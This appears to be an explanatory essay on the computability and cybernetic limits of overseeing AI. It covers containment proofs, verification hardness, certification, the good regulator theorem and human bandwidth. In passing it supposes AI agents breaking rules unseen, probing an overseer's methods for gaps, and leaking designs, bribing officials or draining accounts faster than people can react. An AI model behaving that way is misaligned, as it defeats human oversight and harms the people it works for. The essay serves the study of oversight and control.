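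An agent that predicts itself can also act differently as a result. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. In standard game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. An agent of this new kind expects its copy to choose as it does, so it expects 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. In repeated play, these agents are guaranteed to approach only what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. The result can differ from a Nash equilibrium.

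*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a more realistic standard, which does not require agents to know everything that follows from what they know. Roughly, an agent keeps testing every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and follows those that yield the rewards they predict. Such agents learn to treat even a bet on a distant digit of π as a lottery if they cannot find a pattern. The paper also proves which strategies such agents can settle on when they play each other.

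### Simulating an equal without an endless loop

Programs that can read each other's code don't need an oracle to avoid the endless loop. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program can safely cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma if it does so only with exact copies of itself. But this is fragile, because changing a single character makes two such programs defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that reacts to what its opponent does instead of how its code is written:

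```
program F, facing opponent Q:
    with probability ε, cooperate
    otherwise run Q against F, and do what Q does
```

When two copies of F meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again. At each level, the program has a chance ε of cooperating without running its opponent, which ends the chain. The chain averages 1/ε levels, counting the original program. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 levels, and the chance of going beyond 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The program at the last level cooperates and every level above copies it, so both players always cooperate.

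An opponent cannot gain by exploiting F. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, F cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q. With the payoffs given earlier, the opponent then earns 1.1 + 0.9q on average, which is 2 points if it always cooperates and 1.1 if it always defects. Two copies of F are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) explains. However, F also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though F could earn more by defecting, a drawback discussed in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

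Other programs, based on Löb's theorem, cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that such proofs may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. F, by contrast, only has to run its opponent. But running opponents has limits with three or more players, as the same paper discusses. If each program had to run two others and ε were 0.05, each run would lead to 1.9 more on average, and the chance of ever finishing would be only about 5 percent.

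The same device ends the loop in matching pennies. Suppose each player shows heads with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs the opponent's program, with the matcher copying the result and the mismatcher doing the opposite. The matcher then shows heads 52.6 percent of the time and the mismatcher 50.1 percent, and the matcher wins 50.0 percent of the rounds. Simulating the opponent gives the matcher almost no advantage because the simulation uses its own random numbers. The simulated move has the same probabilities as the opponent's actual move but is independent of it.

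Equals can therefore predict each other's probabilities in equilibrium, but not every move. An overseer can use this to catch an AI breaking a rule by choosing at random which tasks to inspect. If she inspects a fifth of them, an AI that knows this still cannot tell which ones unless it can predict her random numbers. The chance that ten violations all escape inspection is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.

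## The proof that superintelligence cannot be contained

Random inspections catch an AI only after it has broken a rule, and with a very capable system a single violation might be a disaster. A more cautious overseer would want a checker that examines every program before it runs and blocks all the harmful ones and no others. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no such checker can exist, a proof they first posted as a preprint in 2016. The proof is correct, but the claim in the title also depends on an assumption about how a superintelligent machine would work.

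### From halting to harm

The proof concerns a machine that runs a program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues divide the guard's work between two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it would not. Control(R, D) blocks R if Harm returns "true" and otherwise lets it run. To show that no program can compute Harm in every case, they construct a program that takes another program T and an input I:

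```
program HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    then run HarmHumans
```

HarmHumans is any routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. T has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people only if T halts on I. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, a Harm function that was always correct would therefore solve the halting problem.

In this proof, containment means blocking every harmful program and also allowing every harmless one, and the theorem shows that no guard can do both. This definition is stricter than the everyday one. A guard that blocks everything fails to meet it, and so does a more useful guard that lets a program run only after finding a proof that it is harmless. But neither would ever let a harmful program through, which most people would call containment.

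HaltHarm itself is easy to contain. Control has to decide whether a program is harmful before it starts, but a monitor could let HaltHarm run and stop it when it reaches HarmHumans, without knowing in advance whether T will halt. Real systems are harder to monitor because their harmful actions are not labeled. A bank transfer, for example, may do damage only in combination with a hundred other steps. Recognizing such harm would remain difficult even if someone could solve the halting problem.

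### One machine that can run every program

The theorem covers a guard that has to judge every program, but the paper's title is about one machine. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two with Assumption 2. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that its possible inputs must include everything such a machine can run, and that its language must contain HarmHumans. They assume this because they consider the machine and the world it deals with to be arbitrarily complex.

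Under this assumption, R is a single program, but its input D may contain the text of any other program. Judging R on every possible input is therefore as hard as judging every program.

The proof works only if the machine carries out whatever program it finds in its input, including any call to HarmHumans. The ability to simulate any program is not enough. Suppose an interpreter, a program that reads and executes other programs line by line, follows every instruction except HarmHumans, which it skips. It is still universal, because it can carry out any calculation, and its language still contains the harmful operation. Yet anyone who reads its code can see that it will never perform that operation. The proof therefore has to assume that the machine obeys harmful instructions, which is a stronger premise than the one in the paper. The danger of such a machine is clear without computability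 theory.

Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is a non-trivial property of programs. The same argument would imply that nobody could know whether a program plays chess well, but people find that out by playing against it.

### The headlines and the Cambridge reply

The researchers' own institutes announced a broader result than the theorem. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, although the text also gives the accurate version, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, reported in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the team had shown that control is impossible.

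Yuan (2021) reported that Alfonseca expected the limit to apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI) too, meaning systems as intelligent as people in a wide variety of fields. He reasoned that such systems would be equivalent to human beings, and asked whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. That may be impossible, but prisons hold most of their inmates without predicting what each one will do. Alfonseca also accepted that the theorem will remain a theoretical exercise if nobody ever builds AGI.

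In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

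CSER also objects to Assumption 2. Even if an AI could run any program, its designers could build it not to run arbitrary ones. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing to point out that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for a reason. A capable AI would likewise choose routines likely to finish and help with its task.

The point about particular programs refutes the title, but the point about arbitrary ones has become weaker since 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run programs, often after reading text by strangers. Developers could avoid this, but they have strong commercial reasons not to. They can still limit what those programs can access, as the interpreter does. CSER concedes that AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

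### A verified kernel and a five-state machine

CSER mentions that engineers have proved an operating system correct. The best-known case is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what all other programs may do. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. Later proofs showed that a program running on seL4 cannot change data without permission, provided the hardware works as assumed.

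Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed such methods for superintelligence. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, while programmers would write a superintelligent machine in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. But people normally consider C Turing-complete, and a kernel has to run programs its designers have never seen. Like the interpreter, it runs the programs it receives and limits what they can do.

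Another of their examples has turned out differently than they expected. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that, among all those with n states that eventually stop, writes the most symbols on a blank tape. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every n. The five-state record holder, found in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. In both the preprint and the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that researchers believed about 40 other five-state machines ran forever but could not prove it.

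An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024. The group proved whether each of the nearly 17 trillion possible five-state machines stops, using a few general methods for most and individual proofs for the hardest. The proof checker Coq verified the result, which confirmed that the machine from 1989 is the champion.

The general problem is still undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly explain in the journal version that people may be able to solve the problem for any given n, but that the algorithm has to become more complex as n grows. A single extra state can make a great difference. The six-state record holder they cite writes more than 10^18,267 symbols. They add that an AI system is far larger than any of these machines. But seL4 is also far larger than a five-state machine, and its designers could prove what it does because they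 wrote it with the proof in mind.

### Networks that nobody designed to be checked

Nobody writes a neural network that way. Training adjusts its numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs are good enough, and this doesn't produce an orderly structure that a proof could follow. This is a much better reason for pessimism than the halting problem.

Even small networks can be hard to verify exactly. Many consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network does only linear arithmetic, which is easy to check. But 300 units allow up to 2^300 combinations, about 10^90. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking such a network against even a simple linear requirement is NP-complete (Agarwal 2026, *No Certificate for Alignment*). A method that was fast for every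 such network would therefore also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an even worse result for an idealized kind of transformer, the type of network behind language models. In the worst case, verifying it takes memory that grows exponentially with its size.

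Unlike the halting theorem, these results apply to finite systems, but they still describe the worst case for a given kind of network. Agarwal notes that exact methods are practical for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers. These methods are far from practical for a large language model. There is also no precise requirement to check such a model against, since nobody can write "does no harm" as a formula about its outputs.

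*On Controllability of AI* defends the focus on worst cases, arguing that in AI safety, as in cryptography, they show what a complete solution would need. It grants that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Worst cases matter if an AI may be looking for gaps in its overseer's methods, but the relevant worst case is the worst system that developers might build and an overseer might accept. The theorems also cover many programs that meet neither condition.

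### Systems that always stop

If undecidability comes from programs that may run forever, developers could try to build only systems that stop, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They call a system aligned if a judge function J(i, o) approves its output o for every input i. A diagonal argument like Strachey's shows that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned in this sense.

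A standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer, so it always stops. If its inputs have L bits, someone could in principle run the network on all 2^L of them and apply J to each output. This makes alignment decidable, but the check is infeasible in practice. With just 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, there are about 10^90 possible inputs.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The system computes its answer, J checks it, and if J rejects it, the system outputs a harmless default instead. In an earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they point out that an agent that calls a language model in a loop may never stop, even though each call does. They propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps, and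 few enough final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to examine each one.

Guaranteeing that a program stops does less to make alignment decidable than the title suggests. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program T for n steps, and output "attack" if T has stopped by then and "hello" if it has not. This program stops on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs "attack" requires deciding whether T ever stops. A fixed limit on the length of the input or on the number of steps makes alignment decidable.

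The filter depends on J, which Melo and colleagues assume a program can compute. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output, and they acknowledge that defining J is the main difficulty. A coding assistant's output is itself a program, so J would have to judge arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem would then apply again unless J may reject programs that it cannot analyze. Melo and colleagues also concede that a system that always stops may still be misaligned.

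### From "no test" to "always misaligned"

Hector Zenil and his colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from undecidability. Their preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Abrahão, Witkowski and Zenil, 2025), calls full alignment mathematically impossible for Turing-complete systems. The version published in PNAS Nexus, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), presents misalignment as inevitable in any sufficiently expressive AI. It bases this on the halting problem and on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system including arithmetic leaves some statements undecided.

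This inference wrongly applies undecidability, a fact about a whole class of systems, to each system in the class. A system can be unpredictable in one respect and predictable in another. For example, the interpreter that skips HarmHumans is Turing-complete, so no general method can predict whether it will finish a given calculation, but it certainly never runs HarmHumans.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest accepting misalignment and relying on a variety of competing AI agents to keep any one from dominating. They held ten debates among language models on ethical topics, with 1,029 comments in all, and assigned some participants to argue against the emerging consensus. Models with openly available weights changed their positions often and covered a wide range of views, while proprietary models mostly kept their positions. These shifts in what chatbots wrote are weak evidence that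 variety would prevent harm. The impossibility argument gives no reason to prefer variety either, because a group of programs running together is itself a program. If the argument were sound, it would apply to the group too.

### Certificates and thin targets

Agarwal considers three properties that an overseer might want in a method for certifying AI systems. The method is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal argues that no method can have all three, and gives two separate reasons.

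One reason is that verifying networks is computationally hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, this is true for any method that has to handle every network. For Turing-complete systems the problem is even undecidable, but Agarwal notes that language models in use are not strictly Turing-complete, because their context and numerical precision are limited.

The other reason is that a tractable method can try only finitely many inputs, so a misaligned system might behave well on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 for numbers above a threshold θ and 0 for the rest. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers between those values, so a tester who tries none of these numbers cannot tell them apart. But the paper defines a verifier as receiving the system itself, and a verifier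 that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Even a tester who sees only outputs could try 0.05, for which the aligned classifier outputs 1 and the other outputs 0.

This part of the argument therefore applies only to testing a system from the outside, not to inspecting its inner workings. The limit on outside testing is serious, because nobody knows which inputs to try on a large network.

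Agarwal also ran an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 units, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method that tracks ranges of values through the network certified areas of up to 49 percent of the square, but was inconclusive for areas of 64 percent or more. Agarwal takes this to confirm that the three properties conflict. But this network is easy to check exactly. With two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output in the square must be at a corner of one of the pieces, and a computer can check all the corners almost instantly.

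Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, reaches a similar hardness result by counting an AI as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any possible input. Yao adds that safe systems have zero volume in the space of possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But whole numbers also have zero volume among the real numbers, and people find them easily because they don't search at random.

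Agarwal's three properties are still useful for interpreting safety claims. For example, a developer who reports good results from adversarial testing has used a method that is tractable but not sound. Agarwal recommends that anyone making such a claim state which property the method gives up and what the remaining guarantee does and does not cover.

### Who verifies the verifier?

A certificate for today's system may not hold after the system changes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, from June 2026, addresses both this problem and the case of a system that does not change. In reply to Melo and colleagues, it grants that someone could in principle check any one finite machine, but points out that no single method can check a requirement for finite machines of every size. An overseer who only has to approve the next machine does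 not need a method that works for every size.

The main new theorem concerns an update procedure that turns each program x into a new program Φ(x). No method can decide, for every x, whether the update leaves its safety unchanged, meaning that x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The theorem assumes that the procedure turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it doesn't cover a procedure that accepts only safe changes. The paper acknowledges that restricting updates can avoid the result, with some loss of self-improvement.

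The paper then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if the current version is known to be. Its own example contradicts this. A program in the example is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes every answer except the one for the input 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, and anyone can predict this. The general question is undecidable only because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the current version is safe.

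A system that never stops changing what it computes can still have a lasting certificate, although the paper claims that only a system that has stopped changing can have one. For example, a program's first version could print one digit of π, its second version two, and so on. The program would change forever, but a short proof shows that no version would ever print a letter.

Some developers hope to have one AI supervise another, but then who supervises the supervisor? According to the paper, adding more levels of AIs, each checking the one below it, never helps because the AI at the top always lacks a certificate. This argument assumes that every supervisor is Turing-complete and modifies itself in ways that could make it unsafe. Developers can avoid the second condition by preventing supervisors from modifying themselves.

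The paper requires such powerful supervisors on the grounds that a weaker one can observe only part of a system's behavior, and the system could misbehave elsewhere. This is true of a supervisor that only runs tests, but one that reads code can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, anyone who reads a program whose only line is "return 0" can tell that it returns 0 for every input.

A proof checker can end the regress. It is a small, fixed program that confirms each step of a proof, even a proof about a program far more complicated than itself, and people can examine it directly. The proofs about seL4 rely on such a checker. The regress is a more serious problem if all the supervisors are trained networks, since nobody can currently prove much about any of them.

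### What no certifier can do

Großmann's November 2026 paper is more careful than its sweeping title suggests. Großmann argues that no one can give general guarantees of alignment across open-ended conditions of use, but accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. The conclusion depends on the words "general" and "open-ended". Großmann cites Alfonseca and colleagues for a limit on monitoring a system while it runs. But their proof concerns verdicts on whole programs, and a monitor could stop HaltHarm before it does harm.

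The paper's most persuasive point, which has little to do with computability, is that even very rare failures add up when people use a system on a large scale. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails a thousand times a day. Formal guarantees could prevent some of these failures, but Großmann notes that they are only as good as the specification and the model of the world behind them.

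The original theorem still shows that nobody can build a universal certifier, one that judges every program correctly. A regulator should therefore distrust any company that offers one, and should not promise a verdict on every system developers submit. It can instead require developers to provide evidence that their system is safe, and refuse approval if they don't. Some safe systems would then stay off the market because nobody could show that they were safe.

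## Whether a regulator must match what it regulates

After people approve an AI system, they still have to keep its effects within acceptable limits while it runs. Some writers argue that people cannot do this if the system is more complex than they are. They usually rely on two results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published the law of requisite variety in 1956, and he and the engineer Roger Conant published the good regulator theorem in 1970. In both results, a regulator is anything, such as a thermostat or a helmsman, that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances.

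### Sixteen drifts and four turns

Ashby's law compares the number of possible disturbances with the number of responses. Suppose the wind can push a ship off course to the right by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 15, and the helmsman can turn it back by 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees. The table shows how many degrees off course the ship ends up, with negative numbers for too far left. Each cell lists its results in the same order as the drifts in its row.

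| Drift | No turn | Turn back 4° | Turn back 8° | Turn back 12° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −4, −3, −2, −1 | −8, −7, −6, −5 | −12, −11, −10, −9 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −4, −3, −2, −1 | −8, −7, −6, −5 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −4, −3, −2, −1 |
| 12, 13, 14, 15 | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

A good helmsman can always bring the ship to within 3 degrees of its course, which leaves four possible headings. No other way of choosing turns can leave fewer. With 16 drifts and four turns, the helmsman must use at least one turn for four or more drifts, and each of those drifts then leads to a different heading.

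In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby measured variety in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

For the ship, this gives 4 bits − 2 bits = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

The law assumes that no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. A ship tied to a dock points the same way whatever the wind does, so a single response deals with all 16 disturbances. Ashby's example of such passive protection was a tortoise's shell. The reference page *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for it by subtracting a term K, the variety the protection absorbs. For the tied ship, K is 4 bits, so the law no longer requires any variety in the responses.

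Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety a "limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good designs. Ashby also held that the law does not depend on experiment, since it follows from how the outcomes are arranged in a table. Anyone who applies it to AI therefore has to show that the real situation has a table of the right kind.

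Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R | D)]

The term in brackets is how much information about the disturbance the regulator uses in its responses. Suppose all 16 drifts are equally likely, but the helmsman relies on a lookout who can only call out "less than 8" or "8 or more". The lookout supplies one bit, so at least 3 bits of uncertainty about the heading remain, equivalent to eight equally likely headings, even though the helmsman has four turns to choose from.

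Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) links the law to Claude Shannon's theorem that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel carries. Similarly, a regulator can remove no more uncertainty from an outcome than the amount of information that passes through the regulator. This version matters most for oversight because it covers both what an overseer can find out and what she can do.

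### What the good regulator theorem proves

The theorem in Conant and Ashby's (1970) *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* is weaker than the title, which seems to imply that nobody can oversee an AI without something like a working copy of it.

In their setup, the system is in some state S, the regulator makes a response R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always makes the same response to the same state, so its response is a function of S.

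The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes makes one response and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. One of those outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. If the regulator always chose the response leading to that outcome when in that state, the probabilities would become more unequal and the entropy of the outcomes would fall, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomize only between responses with the same outcome. For example, a helmsman might toss a coin to decide between turning 4 degrees left and 356 degrees right. Both turns give the same final heading, so the coin toss is harmless but unnecessary, and the simplest regulator would always use the same turn.

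Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, but say that "the ones which are not are all unnecessarily complex". Their title leaves out this qualification. They also use "good" and "model" in unusual senses. A helmsman who always steers onto the same rock is a good regulator by their definition, because the outcome is always the same. A regulator that does the same thing in every state of the system counts as a model, since a constant response is still a function of the state.

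The AI safety researcher John Wentworth raised another problem in 2021. As *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains, the original theorem assumes that the regulator sees the complete state of the system, so it has nothing to infer. Wentworth therefore studied a regulator that sees only an observation, such as a wind reading, and tries to maximize its expected success. He showed that if this regulator has no needless variation, it responds identically to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the system's state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the same for regulators that minimize entropy.

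Such a regulator behaves as if it first worked out the probabilities and then ignored everything else about the observation. But the theorem covers only behavior, and internally the regulator might look up its response in a long list.

Wentworth then found a condition under which a regulator does have to store a model. Suppose a harbor pilot studies the charts in the morning, can take only a page of notes with her, and learns only on arrival which berth the ship will use. She could write down a single course if the ship always used the same berth, but if it might use any berth, she has to note everything in the charts that could affect the route to any of them.

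In the theorem, the charts are X, the notes are M, the berth is Y and the true state of the harbor is S. Wentworth assumes that the tasks are varied enough that whenever two sets of charts support different conclusions about the harbor, the best course differs for at least one berth. He also assumes that the pilot steers as well as possible and that her notes contain no more information than she needs to do so. The notes then correspond exactly to P(S | X), the probabilities for the state of the harbor given the charts. They could be in a private code, so another person might have to watch how she uses them to work out what they mean.

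Similarly, a neural network's parameters have to store what it learned in training for use in later tasks. But training does not guarantee the best possible performance or the most compact storage, so the theorem at most suggests what to expect. The theorem also shows why an overseer may need only a small model. The pilot needs detailed notes because her possible tasks are varied, and someone with a single task could use much shorter ones.

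### Thermostats, doorstops and detectives

A reader who commented on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a thermostat regulates a room without modeling anything. One answer comes from *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), which proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, although the beliefs may be trivial.

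In this account, a regulator is good if there is a collection of acceptable combined states of the regulator and its environment that the two never leave once they are in it. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19. The room and heater then cycle through the same four states forever: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20.

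An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs are always true, and they change consistently with each new temperature reading. Virgo and colleagues prove that the same method works for every good regulator in any environment whose changes are not random. In each case, the belief is the set of environment states that can occur together with the regulator's present state.

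They stress that the observer supplies part of this interpretation by choosing what counts as the regulator and what counts as success. They also say the interpretation is useless for a doorstop, which holds a door open but has only one state, so the belief an observer can attribute to it never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, with beliefs that follow the evidence closely.

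The theorem therefore sets no minimum on how much information a regulator must have. The thermostat works with only two states, although the air in the room has an enormous number. Nor does the theorem require an overseer to be as complex as the AI it oversees.

### What general agents have to know

An agent that can achieve many different goals does need detailed knowledge. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out a model of its environment from its choices. The model consists of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The proof makes these assumptions:

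- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, there are at least two actions, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the complete state of the environment and does not randomize.
- For every goal that consists of up to n steps in order, or of a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

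Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. An experimenter has an agent choose between two goals, making the door open at most 60 times in 100 pulls or making it open more than 60 times. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and a competent agent will usually choose the likelier one. The experimenter repeats this with other thresholds until the agent's choice switches. If it switches at about 70, the lever probably works about 70 percent of the time.

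Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate P̂ is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose an agent achieves goals of up to 251 steps at least 80 percent as often as the best possible agent would. For an event with a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.05. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the formula allows an error of about 0.003, three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable and still know little about rare events, including disasters.

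The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Their choices show which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can derive useful limits on the probabilities from those choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize or see only part of their environment. For the result to apply to agents that randomize, they must do at least half as well as possible, and the estimates derived from their choices are less accurate.

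An overseer who only wants to prevent certain kinds of damage does not need to achieve every possible goal, so these theorems do not require her to have a detailed model of the AI. They may even help her, because if a capable agent's choices contain a model of its environment, she could in principle extract that model by asking the right questions and use it to forecast how the agent would pursue a given goal.

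### How much people can take in

In discussing AI agents, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) states the law of requisite variety in a strict form, in which complete control of a system requires at least as much variety in the regulator as in the system. People may still be able to control an AI with billions of parameters, because they rarely need complete control of anything. The law applies only to disturbances that would change the outcome being regulated. A ship's engine, for example, has far more possible states than the helmsman has ways to turn the wheel, but almost none of them affect the heading.

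A better argument concerns human bandwidth, the amount of information people can take in and act on in a given time. Ashby anticipated it in an exercise for his readers. A general faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits per letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, about 6 percent of the enemy's 10 million. Even with perfect intelligence about the enemy, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day, so he cannot have a separate response to everything the enemy might do.

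AI agents make the mismatch much worse. A person who approves or rejects one action every ten seconds can review 2,880 in eight hours. In the same time, 1,000 agents that each take one important action a minute would take 480,000, so she could review 0.6 percent of them. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, reports that practitioners already find that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of agents. Even if the agents honestly reported every decision they were unsure about, there could be more reports than people could review.

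People need to give fewer commands than these numbers suggest. If one in 1,000 of the 480,000 actions is harmful, specifying which 480 to block takes only about 5,500 bits, because the rest need no correction. In principle, two people's yes-or-no decisions could carry that much information. But someone or something must first examine all 480,000 actions to find the harmful ones, so oversight is limited more by how much people can examine than by how many commands they can give.

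### Ways around the bottleneck

Overseers can avoid much of this work by regulating outcomes instead of actions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It lists requisite variety as one of four requirements for control, and argues that people may keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. How much variety an overseer needs then depends heavily on which outcomes are acceptable. If a ship's captain accepts any heading within 3 degrees of the course, the helmsman needs four turns, but two are enough if the captain accepts 7 degrees.

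Overseers can also narrow what an AI may do. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent give refunds, but only from an account that holds $5,000. The agent could make many kinds of mistakes, and customers could trick it in many ways, but the shop cannot lose more than $5,000 in refunds. The owner sets this one limit in advance, and it protects against many disturbances at once without the owner having to foresee any of them. The limit also makes the agent less useful, because the agent cannot give a refund larger than the balance.

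Tools add to the responses a person can make. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees makes one decision, after which the thermostat turns the heating on and off thousands of times. The law applies to the person and the tool together, so the person does not have to supply all the variety. *The CASE Framework* recommends a similar division of labor for AI agents, in which machines handle the variety while people set the boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. It also cites a US-led standards initiative that considers real-time human oversight of agents impossible in practice without such help.

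For example, an automated monitor could read all 480,000 actions and send the 2,000 most suspicious to a person, who has time to review that many. If those 2,000 included 90 percent of the harmful actions, the reviewer would see 432 of the 480 harmful actions and miss 48. Wolpert's theorems do not rule out this arrangement, because they allow one device to control another's answers as long as two independent devices do not control each other's. Missing 48 harmful actions a day might be acceptable if they are mistaken refunds, but not if they are attacks on a power grid.

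### Harms that get through

All of these methods work less well as the possible harms become more varied. An agent with wide powers might leak a design, bribe an official or corrupt a database, and each of these needs a different remedy. Switching the agent off stops all three, provided that people can manage without it. If a hospital depends on the agent to schedule operations and order medicines, a shutdown also does harm, so the staff need a separate response to each problem. Strictly limiting what the agent can do would help, but people want general-purpose agents because they can do many things.

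An overseer with many possible responses can still fail if harm happens faster than she can react. If an agent can empty a bank account in one second and a person takes ten seconds to react, her "cancel" button is useless. Chin and colleagues therefore count how often a regulator can intervene as part of its variety. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* similarly argues that a regulator fails if corrective information cannot pass through it quickly enough, however good its rules are. A bank could hold every large transfer for an hour, which would give people time to react but lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

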